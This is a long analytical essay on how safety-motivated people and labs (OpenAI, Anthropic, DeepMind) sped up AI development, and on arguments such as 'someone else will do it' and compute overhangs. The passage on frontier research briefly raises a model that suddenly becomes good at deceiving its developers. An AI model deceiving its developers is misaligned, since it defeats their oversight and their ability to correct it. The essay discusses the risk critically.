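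By 24 June Altman had a plan to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", starting with seven to ten people in a spare building in Mountain View. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". He proposed that he, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz govern the project. He and Musk had also been discussing a public letter in favour of regulation. Altman thought they should release it once the lab got going, with the message that, now they were building AI, he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

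Regulation would have needed other people's agreement, and OpenAI's founders put it off until they had started building. They did plan some internal safeguards. The Verge's list of exhibits from the trial describes an October proposal for a "Safety Board" with Altman and Musk as its first two members. In November Altman suggested bylaws requiring researchers to get the board's consent before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity. The bylaws would have governed releases but left the lab free to build whatever it liked.

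Musk gave a simpler account in court. Fortune (2026) quotes his testimony that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. Musk dated the conversation to 2015. Metz and colleagues open their history with his birthday party that July, which Page attended. If the quarrel happened there, it came about two months after Altman's first email and a month after Musk had agreed to the plan. It could have strengthened his resolve, but the project was already under way. According to Hagey, the idea also came from conversations between Altman and Thiel, DeepMind's first big investor, about how much progress DeepMind was making.

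### From a safe alternative to a competitor

OpenAI was already competing with DeepMind for staff before it announced itself on 11 December 2015. That morning Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers". He proposed raising their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Later he reported that the recruits felt great and were joking that DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. OpenAI's moral purpose gave them a reason to turn down more money, which gave OpenAI an advantage in hiring.

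Musk had already objected to his partners' plan to announce $100 million of funding, because it would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted to say $1 billion and offered to cover whatever others didn't provide. The money came in more slowly. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in Fortune (2024), it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else as a nonprofit.

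By February 2016, ten weeks after OpenAI's launch, Musk was urging his colleagues to achieve something significant within six to nine months, so that talented people would "sit up and take notice". He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He added that OpenAI needed the best people in the world or it would "get whipped by Deepmind". Greg Brockman, another founder, had already raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000, and Musk told him to raise them further.

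In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted in the published version, warned Musk that giving AI away to everyone would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse. Musk forwarded the message to his partners. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, agreed that an unscrupulous person with enough computers could use openly published work to build something dangerous, and said OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He thought everyone should share the benefits of AI, but that OpenAI didn't have to share the science. He still considered sharing the right policy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup." The founders had considered this objection within a month of OpenAI's launch, but they planned to act on it later.

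The safety movement began funding OpenAI in 2017, when Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years. This could have been as much as a third of what OpenAI raised from donors other than Musk. In return, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money. It was therefore trying to influence OpenAI as well as fund it, which complicates the argument of critics who say that worried people only ever speed AI up.

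The distrust that led to OpenAI's founding soon arose among its own founders. In September 2017 they were arguing about who would control a planned for-profit company. The Tech Emails Files includes a message in which Sutskever told Musk, "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we." Sutskever argued that they should therefore not create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator either. Musk left the board in February 2018. The Verge (2026) reports that he wrote that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's ability to compete with Google and DeepMind. By his own account, then, he was at least partly unhappy that OpenAI was not winning the race.

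### Larger models, and the move that woke DeepMind

OpenAI's early work covered robots, video games and much else. Its first GPT language model appeared in 2018 and attracted little attention. Dario Amodei, who led safety research there, wanted a bigger one. He told Hao (2025), for *Empire of AI*, that if a model was strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences", people could correct it and researchers could study how it responded. His colleague Geoffrey Irving remembers that they struggled for a while to get language models to follow instructions, then decided to "just make the language models stronger".

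Mallaby (2026) judges in *The Infinity Machine* that the aggressive scaling favoured by Amodei, Irving and Paul Christiano became "the starting gun in a destabilizing AI race". He was writing about GPT-2, the 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). But Christiano told Ngo that he did not support scaling up GPT-2, and Ngo understands that Christiano opposed it inside OpenAI. Safety researchers were also not the only people behind the project. Alec Radford and Sutskever had been mainly responsible for the first GPT, and neither had come to language models to study safety.

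Amodei's part in GPT-3 is clearer. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Hao reports that Amodei wanted to train it on all 10,000 advanced chips in a new supercomputer Microsoft was building for OpenAI, at a time when doctoral students at the best universities felt lucky to have ten. Some colleagues suggested scaling up more gradually. Amodei wanted to go as fast as possible but hold the result back, so that OpenAI would have a long lead to use for safety work. Ngo understands that he also wanted a lead over China.

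The plan depended on OpenAI not selling the model, and Amodei didn't control that decision. In June 2020 OpenAI began offering customers access to GPT-3. Hao writes that this stirred interest in large language models at Google, Meta and the big Chinese companies, though mostly among researchers whose bosses were not yet willing to spend much. The paper on scaling laws, published that January, also helped guide others. Ngo accused Amodei of being unwilling to hold the paper back, but he based this only on Amodei's position as team leader and senior author, and has since withdrawn the charge.

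Irving had moved to DeepMind in October 2019 and found it paying little attention to language models. Hassabis and other senior scientists there thought an intelligent machine would need "grounding", meaning some experience of a real or simulated world, which language alone could not provide. Ngo remembers a 2019 talk in which Jan Leike, another safety researcher, told DeepMind's safety team that he expected AGI in about six years. Ngo's impression is that almost nobody at the company except Legg agreed.

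Irving reproduced a paper he had written at OpenAI. "Language Is Enough" argued that a model can learn a great deal about the world by reading, because text records the knowledge of people who have lived in it. According to Mallaby, Irving also knew that OpenAI had already built models more than ten times larger than GPT-2, but couldn't say so openly. His message was that DeepMind had to do better. "A race for supremacy had begun without DeepMind even realizing it," Mallaby writes. In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. The company publicly described the model, which had 280 billion parameters, in December 2021.

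Mallaby thinks Irving's arrival "tipped the balance" at DeepMind, and Ngo agrees. Hao also mentions Irving's memo, but says the lab put more resources into language models because of GPT-3. Both causes were at work in 2020, and the published accounts don't separate their effects. If Hao is right, DeepMind would probably have followed OpenAI fairly soon without Irving, and his move saved it some months. Either way, OpenAI's safety researchers contributed to the result, since Amodei had pushed for GPT-3 and Irving had brought the case for scaling to DeepMind.

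### Anthropic

At the end of 2020 Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. Anthropic has presented the split as a disagreement about safety. Hao accepts this but thinks it was also about power. The group believed that Altman had settled the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 in advance, while letting people who disagreed think they still had a say. They thought this way of running a company could one day be catastrophic. Amodei also wanted more control over how AI developed.

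They considered staying to argue for better safety practices, so they did not simply take the first option they saw. But scaling laws implied that each generation of models would cost much more to train than the last, so a new company would find it harder to catch up the longer it waited. "We're on a clock," one of those who left told Hao. This argument for hurrying applies only to a company that plans to train such models itself, not to a group that wants to study other people's models or campaign against building them.

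Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. The second raised $580 million in April 2022, about $500 million of it from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried. Together the two rounds raised about five times what OpenAI had received from all its donors as a nonprofit.

Bankman-Fried was a follower of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Hao connects its thinking to expected value, which is how good or bad an outcome would be multiplied by how likely it is. She cites a 2013 paper in which William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, estimated that a person who took a morally ambiguous job to get rich and give the money away could do forty times as much good as a charity worker. She calls his numbers arbitrary. The same reasoning could make a large investment in a careful AI lab look like a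 bargain to anyone who trusted the estimate of how much the lab would reduce the danger. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. This is a reason not to treat a donor's altruism as proof of good judgement, though it does not show that he was insincere about AI.

Anthropic said in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of its model, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Ngo gives Anthropic credit for this. One commenter on his post thinks it may have been among the most consequential decisions in the history of AI safety, because Claude could have become the household name instead of ChatGPT. The same commenter would like the story confirmed by someone with less of a stake in it than Amodei, who has told it in an interview. Another commenter wishes Anthropic had released Claude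 first, so that a more careful company would have had the advantage.

The restraint gained little time. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, about half a year after Anthropic had trained Claude. Hao reports that OpenAI's executives hurried because they had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If so, Anthropic's unreleased model led a rival to move faster, even though Anthropic had given up the benefits of going first.

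Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. The next month the news site TechCrunch obtained a document in which the company told investors it planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the strongest AI of the day. A year later its Claude 3 Opus beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on many standard tests, and in October 2024 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to offer the public a model that could operate a computer by itself. It has remained one of the leading AI companies.

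Critics often describe this as a broken promise, though Anthropic's published statement of March 2023 did not rule out building the most capable model. It said that Anthropic did not generally publish its work on capabilities, because it did "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", and that it would be thoughtful about demonstrating new abilities. Many people in the safety movement had understood that Anthropic would stay slightly behind the leaders. Ngo thinks Amodei shared that intention and should have stated it publicly, since his employees and supporters could then have held him to it. According to Ngo, no employee has publicly resigned over the change. That could mean they were satisfied with the reasons for it, or that it came too gradually for any one step to seem worth resigning over.

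Ngo also accuses Amodei of racing for Anthropic to solve a problem he helped create by racing for OpenAI. Amodei's work on GPT-3 is well established, but whether it helped create the problem depends on how soon others would have built such models without him.

### ChatGPT and the labs that came after it

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". Within about two months it had an estimated 100 million users. Google's management declared a "code red", and in April 2023 the company merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, to build a competing model. According to Hao, Mark Zuckerberg came to regret that Meta had not joined the trend, and Chinese companies that had treated large language models as a sideline began to fund them heavily. Ngo calls the launch one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI. That seems right, because ChatGPT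 persuaded the people who controlled the money, whereas GPT-3 had mostly interested researchers.

It is less clear that worry about safety caused the launch of ChatGPT. Some of the methods behind it came from alignment researchers, but Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, doesn't remember whether the team used safety to justify releasing it. He expects they thought somebody else would do it if they didn't. When a commenter asked whether the team included people who cared a lot about alignment, another replied that Leike, who had moved to OpenAI by then, had announced the product on social media. The first commenter looked for the post but couldn't find it. The launch looks more like an ordinary commercial decision made under pressure from a rival.

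Besides ChatGPT, the chatbots closest to release in 2022 were Claude and DeepMind's Sparrow, and people who had gone into AI because of its dangers had worked on all three. Ngo points out that the "someone else" each team expected to go ahead was mostly the other two teams. He calls this a colossal failure of coordination. Because there were so few teams, and many of their members had worked together or knew each other well, an agreement to wait would have been much easier to reach than a worldwide pause, although it would not have held back anyone outside the group for long.

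Two more labs followed. In March 2023 Musk registered a new AI company, xAI, and signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause, which Hassabis had refused to sign. Musk said he wanted to build an AI that would seek the truth, because he thought OpenAI was training its models to be politically correct. Ngo has some sympathy for this, since he thinks other labs have used the word "safety" to cover political restrictions on what their models say. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* quotes Altman as saying at the trial that Musk instead acted out of jealousy and was trying to beat OpenAI down while starting a competitor. The two men were opponents in court, so neither is a neutral witness to the other's motives.

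In November 2023 Sutskever and three other members of OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Sutskever resigned the following May and in June 2024 co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which promised to build a safe superintelligence and sell nothing else along the way. This was meant to protect it from the commercial pressure that he and others blamed for the behaviour of existing labs. Yet the founders also said they planned to "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. Sutskever has since moved away from the idea of working in isolation until the system is finished. In a podcast interview quoted by one of Ngo's commenters, he said he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually, because people find it hard to imagine systems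 that don't exist yet.

Altman and Musk distrusted Google, the Amodeis distrusted Altman, and Musk and Sutskever each came to distrust OpenAI, which they had helped to found. These suspicions may all have been reasonable, but starting a new lab did not close the old one, so each founder added a competitor to a field they had called dangerous. Most of them also had other reasons, including ambition, money and personal dislike, and the documents rarely show how much each reason counted.

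In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI would become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with and start helping any project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. To keep this promise, OpenAI's leaders would have to decide that a rival shared their values. The rivals who cared most visibly about safety came to include several people who had left OpenAI because they did not trust those leaders.

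## The case for building at the frontier, and whether others would have done it anyway

In the 2018 charter, OpenAI also explained why its leaders built AI systems instead of only warning about them. It wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with AGI's effects on society, because advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough. Anthropic gives a similar reason for existing. In a passage quoted by Hacker News commenter kouteiheika, the company calls its position "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming anyway, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused labs at the frontier than developers who care less about safety.

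This argument supplies the premise that the politician's syllogism lacks, which is a reason to prefer building AI to staying out. It first claims that somebody will build AGI whatever careful people do, so staying out prevents little harm. It also claims that AGI will turn out better if careful people are among the leaders, so joining in does some good. Either claim could be false while the other is true. If rivals would have taken ten years longer, staying out would have delayed AGI by a decade. If careful people behave like everyone else once they run a large company, their joining adds little besides another competitor.

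The argument is also convenient for people who have other reasons to build. In evidence to Canadian parliamentarians, published on openparliament.ca, a witness listed "If we don't do it, somebody else will" among the companies' motives, along with the desire to make "tons of money" and, for some people, a wish to see AI replace humanity.

People can accept the argument and still doubt it. One Anthropic employee who works on capabilities has written that the work reduces existential risk on balance, but that there is around a 25% chance that it is "a horrible mistake" and immensely harmful. Such a bet can be reasonable, but only if the harm done if the employee is wrong would be less than three times the good done if the employee is right. That isn't obvious when the possible harms include extinction. The same employee thinks that capabilities work at other labs is probably quite bad for the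 world. If staff at several labs each think their own work is good and the other labs' work is bad, they can't all be right.

Insiders seldom argued the matter in public before ChatGPT. One of the few notable exceptions, according to *What just happened?*, was a partial defence of OpenAI by Jacob Hilton, who worked there on a web-browsing model. Since ChatGPT's release, the labs and their supporters have given four main reasons for thinking that careful people do more good at the frontier than elsewhere.

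### Influence over norms and law

A commenter on *What just happened?* argues that if everyone worried about AI had stayed out of the industry for the past 15 years, Google Brain, Facebook, Nvidia and many academics would still have made progress, though more slowly. But no head of a leading lab would have warned the public about extinction, and people who warned senators would have looked like total outsiders. If they had made any headway, the labs would have campaigned against them. The commenter thinks even the pause movement owes a great deal to the companies it wants to stop.

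Labs have also copied one another's safety rules. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards as models become more capable. DeepMind published a comparable framework in May 2024. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* lists DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft among the labs with similar policies and proposes a law requiring such disclosures, so that no lab could withdraw them later.

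Anthropic and OpenAI have since asked for binding rules. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed legal duties for developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Three months later Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, committed OpenAI to pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. Legislators may listen more closely to companies that would have to obey the rules than to a campaign group making the same proposals.

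This influence seems weaker at labs that didn't already have worried people inside them. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to Ngo on LessWrong, says that Anthropic's example led to somewhat weaker rules at OpenAI and DeepMind but not at xAI. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, only requires xAI to follow its own framework, which the post calls primitive. DeepMind's framework also lets the company treat a release as acceptable if rival models are about as capable and have few safeguards, because one more such model adds little risk. This makes "someone else will do it" part of a safety policy and allows the least careful company to loosen the standard for the others. The same post says that Anthropic backtracked in 2026 on a commitment not to release dangerous models.

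Some critics think a careful lab will end up resisting the slowdown its founders might have wanted. In an online debate a few months after GPT-4 came out, one of them argued that a lab needs investors and talented staff, and will struggle to attract either if it says too loudly that AI should slow down until someone can show it is safe. He concluded that such a lab would oppose any rule that substantially slowed its progress. His opponent replied that a rule covering every company needn't hurt any one of them, and that large companies in other industries have often supported regulation that slowed them down.

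The proposals of 2026 show that leading labs can at least support regulation. But asking for safety requirements is different from asking for slower progress, and investors have little reason to fear rules that their company already follows. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) went somewhat further, writing that he expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is easy to say in advance, so the critic's narrower claim will remain untested until a lab has to give up a profitable model.

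Even if labs have influence, another worried employee may add little to it. Marks, the team leader at Anthropic, wrote in his discussion with Ngo that joining a lab to gain political leverage inside it is currently a weak plan. He expects employees to lose leverage quickly as AI takes over more of the research, and says Anthropic already has many capabilities staff who care about safety. In his experience, its leaders have responded to good arguments without pressure from staff, though he admits that if they have tricked him into thinking so, they could trick others too.

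### Safety research that needs the strongest models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the need to study frontier systems as a major reason the company exists. It argues that some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods also work only on large models, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other while a person judges between them. Researchers need to see how a method changes as models grow, and if large models prove very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to provide convincing evidence of it. *The Checklist*, a plan written from inside Anthropic, says that the company's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* reports that the company's best safety work came from its most capable models.

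Anthropic wrote that it had to make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working on outdated systems.

The need to study strong models is a reason to work with them once they exist, but not to build them sooner. Suppose researchers can study some kind of deception only in models of a certain strength, and catastrophe becomes possible with models ten times stronger. Building the weaker model a year early lets the research start a year early. If the stronger models also come a year early, the researchers have just as long to finish, and they lose a year for working on problems that don't need such models. A commenter on *What just happened?* makes a similar point about faults that companies would notice and fix anyway. Research at the frontier therefore gains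 time only if it also delays the stronger models, or if the lab follows the frontier without advancing it.

Researchers could also study models that others have built. Marks recommends several organisations that do safety research or testing outside the AI companies. But outsiders depend on what the companies let them see. The LessWrong reply to Ngo cites METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, for the point that an evaluation that could rule out catastrophic risk would need access to a model's internal workings or to its training. This is a good reason for some safety researchers to work inside labs, or for governments to require labs to admit outsiders, but a weaker reason to found another lab.

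The value of the research also depends on how hard safety turns out to be. Anthropic considers three possibilities: existing methods may be almost enough, a large scientific effort may be necessary, or the problem may be essentially unsolvable. In the last case, the company says, its role would be to provide the evidence and sound the alarm. It warns that the signs could be sudden and hard to spot, and says it should assume the problem might be unsolvable until it has enough evidence otherwise. One critic of the plan notes that Anthropic wants to study large models partly because it expects them to surprise people, but argues that if one of the surprises is a model that suddenly becomes good at deceiving its developers, training ever larger models quickly is a very risky way to find out.

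### A lead to spend on caution

If a lab's nearest rival is six months behind, the lab can stop for six months to test and repair its model without falling behind. This appeals to people who expect the last steps before AGI to be the most dangerous, because a careful leader could pause then. Amodei had a similar plan for GPT-3, but he didn't control the decision to sell it.

This plan is hard to reconcile with the claim that others would have built the same thing anyway, because the plan relies on a long lead over rivals, while the claim excuses the lab only if that lead is short. If rivals would have needed only six more months, the careful lab has done little harm by going first, but it also has only about six months to use. If it has a three-year lead, it may have brought the technology forward by as much as three years.

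A small lead might still be useful if the leader used it at exactly the right moment. It would have to recognise that moment and then give up revenue while its rivals caught up. Ngo compares this plan to that of an investor who believes the stock market is in a bubble but intends to stay in while prices rise and sell before they fall. It could work, but most people who try it lose money, and their buying makes the bubble bigger.

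OpenAI's charter offered another way to avoid a race by promising to help a careful rival instead of competing with it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. Altman's 2026 principles promise collaboration at difficult moments but contain no commitment to stop competing. Euronews (2026) compared the two documents and found a shift towards the idea that society must contend with each level of AI capability as it comes. If companies release each level as soon as it is ready, none of them builds up a lead to use later.

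### Using up the slack early

An overhang is unused potential, such as idle computing power, that could allow a sudden jump in capabilities once someone uses it. Suppose nobody trains large models for ten years while chips keep getting cheaper. The first company to try could then go from weak models to very strong ones in a few quick steps. If companies scale up early instead, they use up the overhang, and later progress depends on better chips.

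One commenter on *What just happened?* defends this argument by measuring the speed of progress at a given level of capability instead of on a given date. Early work gets AI to each level sooner, when fewer chips exist, so AI advances from that level more slowly. The commenter thinks the most valuable months come when models are close to dangerous, because alignment research and politics both become much easier then. Losing time now could be worth it if it leaves more time at that stage.

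Anthropic's figures can be used to estimate how much time this could be. By 2023 it had observed that the computing power used to train the largest models was growing tenfold a year. It was doubling seven times faster than under Moore's law, by which chips double in power about every two years. Suppose that a dangerous model needs a hundred times more computing power than a merely worrying one. At tenfold growth a year, the industry would get from the worrying model to the dangerous one in two years. If companies were already spending as much as they ever would and had to wait for better chips, it would take 14 years.

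To gain those 12 years, however, the industry must reach its spending limit before the dangerous stretch, and the limit must then stay fixed. So far the limit has kept rising. Ngo cites figures showing that AI investment made up 39% of US real GDP growth in the first nine months of 2025, and that five technology companies were spending more on capital projects than the world was investing in oil and gas production.

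His main objection is the "bottleneck of the gaps", and his chief example is Paul Christiano's arguments. Christiano argued that low investment in AI agents built on language models would leave "dry tinder", so investing more now would significantly slow progress later. He also argued that if researchers avoided RLHF, training based on human feedback, people would underestimate AI for longer and then get a more abrupt shock. He thought it better for the first transformative AI to cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, presumably because a company that has already spent $10 billion has less room to multiply its spending. Each argument is reasonable by itself, but if people speed up investment, algorithms and public awareness at the same time, little remains to limit progress later except the supply of chips.

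Ngo remembers Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would help use up a computing overhang. Altman then tried to increase the supply of chips. When Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, he concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. Altman may have changed his mind, but the positions are hard to reconcile, since someone who fears a surplus of computing power has no obvious reason to add to it. In *Our principles*, Altman writes that OpenAI buys "huge amounts of compute" while its revenue is relatively small, and explains this by his belief in universal prosperity.

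A further problem is that AI might soon be able to improve its own software without needing more chips, a possibility that Christiano and several other safety researchers now take seriously. If it does, the chips that companies bought early will be available for it to use and won't hold it back later. Ngo doesn't expect this, but thinks anyone who does should regret the earlier work. Marks defends much of what Christiano did, but also finds the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

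The commenter's version of the argument is logically coherent, because AI that arrives earlier could still spend longer at each level. But anyone who uses it needs to name the input that will limit progress later and show that neither they nor their allies are trying to increase it.

### Counting good and bad effects alike

Another commenter on the post calls the idea that speeding everything up makes AI safer "a kind of accounting fraud", because people count the good effects of their actions as counterfactual but assume the bad effects would have happened anyway. Someone replies that this is ungenerous and that counterfactual accounting "cuts both ways".

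Suppose there is a 90% chance that another company would have released a similar chatbot at about the same time. A lab that releases one can then fairly claim responsibility for only a tenth of the expected harm from the acceleration. But it can also claim only a tenth of any benefit that the other company would have provided, including the ordinary safety work needed to sell a chatbot. It can take full credit only for benefits that the other company would not have provided.

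Some of the benefits of building at the frontier may well not have happened otherwise. Many companies want a stronger model, but fewer would pay for research into dangers that don't yet trouble their customers, so it can be right to think that others were more likely to have caused the same harm than to have done the same good. Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back in 2022 is a good candidate for such a benefit, since a purely commercial company would have been less likely to do it, though it gained only about half a year. It is a mistake to assume that everything a lab does is equally hard to replace.

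When people say "someone else will do it", that someone else may be making the same argument. Each of the three chatbot teams of 2022 could truthfully say that the other two would go ahead, yet together they were responsible for much more than any one team would have counted as its own effect. Similarly, if a thousand people each bring AI forward by half a day, none of them has done much, but AI arrives about 16 months sooner.

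### How quickly rivals followed

How quickly competitors matched each advance is some evidence of how soon they would have made it on their own. The post *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* argues that the lead of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic was fragile, using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests into one score. The last two rows below come from that comparison, and the others come from the labs' earlier history.

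| Advance | Who followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI offers GPT-3 to customers, June 2020 | DeepMind describes Gopher, December 2021 | 18 months |
| Anthropic trains the first Claude, spring 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT, November 2022 | About 6 months |
| OpenAI releases GPT-4, March 2023 | Anthropic releases Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 12 months |
| Anthropic releases Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 comes within one point, July 2024 | 1 month |
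| OpenAI releases o3, April 2025 | xAI's Grok 4 equals its score, July 2025 | 3 months |

The Chinese company DeepSeek also surprised the industry in January 2025 with a model close to the best American ones. These dates are rough, because labs sometimes finish a model long before announcing it. The post also picked cases in which outsiders nearly caught up. Still, by 2024 and 2025 several companies could evidently match a leading model within months.

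The gaps between OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic are weaker evidence of what would have happened without safety-minded people. Geoffrey Irving, who had come from OpenAI, helped build DeepMind's follow-up to GPT-3. People who had built GPT-3 led Anthropic when it caught up with GPT-4. Both rivals came out of the same movement as OpenAI, so their speed can't show how fast an unconnected company would have been.

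Rivals also learn from the leader. Once OpenAI had shown that people would use a chatbot, others knew what to build and could persuade their bosses to pay for it. A company that followed after six months might have needed several years with nobody to follow. So the leader's absence would usually have caused a delay at least as long as the observed gap. The delay could have been shorter if the leader had hired people who would otherwise have made the same advance at the rival company.

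Estimates of the size of the effect differ. The critic in the debate after GPT-4 guessed that Anthropic's existence had already brought advanced AI forward by three to five months, mainly because OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner than it would have without a competitor. He argued that almost nobody else then offered models as capable as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so without Anthropic, OpenAI could have waited longer before advancing. A contributor to *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, a LessWrong discussion of the company's statement, also thought the two labs were speeding AI up by racing each other, partly because both needed to raise money.

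His opponent thought it was a big leap to conclude that an earlier product meant earlier transformative AI. The opponent argued that if ChatGPT had come out a few months later, the established companies would have continued their research, GPT-4 would have been just as impressive, and politicians would have started paying attention later. The critic answered that the effects of early money and talent compound. Neither could test his view, because they disagreed about whether investors respond mainly to the first striking product or to how good the products are.

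### What cheaper chips alone would have done

Some people think that AI would have reached the same point anyway because computers were getting cheaper. Hao disagrees in *Empire of AI*. In a passage that *What just happened?* quotes, she writes that everything OpenAI did was "the opposite of inevitable" and that the race to build enormous models could only have started there. Ngo thinks she doesn't take Moore's law seriously enough.

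Ngo is right that better hardware would eventually have made such models cheap, but hardware alone would have taken a long time. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, so it needed at least roughly a hundred times as much computing power. By Anthropic's comparison, chips alone take about seven years to provide a tenfold increase at the same cost. A developer who never spent more than GPT-2 cost would have had to wait until the early 2030s to train GPT-3. OpenAI could do it in one year because it decided to spend far more.

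In practice other companies would also have raised their budgets. A rival willing to pay half of what OpenAI paid for GPT-3 would have had to wait about two years for the price to fall far enough, or about four years if it was willing to pay only a quarter. Better algorithms would have shortened the wait. Google could easily have afforded the full price in 2020, so the delay depended mainly on when its managers would have become convinced that large language models were worth it, which hardware trends can't predict. A delay of anywhere from several months to a few years seems plausible, and the evidence doesn't narrow the range much further.

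The same figures give a rough test of the overhang argument. If the boom in language models had started four years later, chips would have been nearly four times better for the money by then. With training growing tenfold a year, companies would have used up that advantage in about seven months, and almost three and a half years of the delay would have remained. This assumes that late starters would have raised their budgets no faster than the real companies did, which may be wrong, since investors might have rushed in. But a commenter on Ngo's post who used to find the overhang argument extremely convincing now also thinks that a four-year delay wouldn't have made later progress much faster.

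Chip improvement also depends partly on the AI boom. After ChatGPT, Nvidia and its suppliers put much more money into better chips and the factories to make them. Without the boom, the overhang would probably have been smaller.

### One actor's weight, then and now

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant in 2017 was a substantial part of what OpenAI raised as a nonprofit. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. Fortune's October 2026 article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* puts their plans for 2026 at as much as $740 billion. At that rate, the four companies would spend $30 million about every 21 minutes, and it would take them less than two hours to spend as much as OpenAI ever received in donations.

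A simple calculation converts such shares into delays. Suppose progress depends on total spending, spending grows by a factor g each year, and an actor responsible for a share s drops out and is not replaced. The rest of the field then reaches any given level of spending ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln(g) years later. The four companies' spending is growing by about 80% a year, so g is 1.8. At that rate, removing 1% of the total would delay the field by about six days, removing 10% by about two months, and removing half by about 14 months.

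This is a crude measure. The four companies' totals include warehouses and ordinary cloud computing as well as AI. If competitors bought the chips that the departing company no longer wanted, the delay would be even shorter. But a small actor can also cause a large change by showing others what is possible. The scaling laws paper and GPT-3 cost very little compared with the spending they later helped inspire. In 2015 few people believed in AGI, so somebody who persuaded a handful of billionaires and scientists could change the field's direction. That kind of influence is much harder to have when the largest companies in the world are already convinced.

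The excuse that others would have done it anyway is therefore weakest for the choices made between about 2015 and 2022. The field was small, the teams knew one another, and the person most likely to replace a worried researcher was often another worried researcher. The number of competitors today doesn't justify those choices, because the choices helped create the competitors. Founding OpenAI or scaling up GPT-3 may still have been right, since a small field also gave careful people more chance to influence what came later. But the founders should have expected a large effect on the pace of AI, and their defenders need to show benefits of a similar size.

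In mid-2022, the opponent in the debate after GPT-4 worried that another successful lab would speed AI up. After ChatGPT appeared, he thought that one more careful company could do much less additional damage. He later wrote that the downside had fallen further, though he remained ambivalent.

The acceleration argument is now much weaker than it was for somebody choosing a job, because one more engineer at a frontier lab probably changes the date of AGI very little. But the engineer's ordinary contribution to making the lab careful is small for the same reason, so "someone else will do it" removes most of the case for taking the job as well as most of the case against it. The decision then depends mostly on what the engineer would do that a replacement wouldn't. Marks, who works at Anthropic, draws a similar conclusion. He thinks it "very unlikely" that a person trying to improve the world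 can do most good by accelerating a favourite AI developer, and would rather see such people in independent research groups, government testing institutes or the labs' safety teams.

The heads of the labs can't claim that their own choices make so little difference. Altman acknowledges that his company has become far more influential in recent years, and much of the spending on data centres depends on the expectation that a few labs will want to use them. If one of those labs cut its orders, or agreed with its two or three closest rivals to wait, that could have a far larger effect than an employee's resignation.

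## The case that faster AI is not a harm

Some people agree that the safety movement sped up AI development but don't regret it. Most of them reject the critics' third step because AI might have saved people who are now dying.

### The lives a delay would cost

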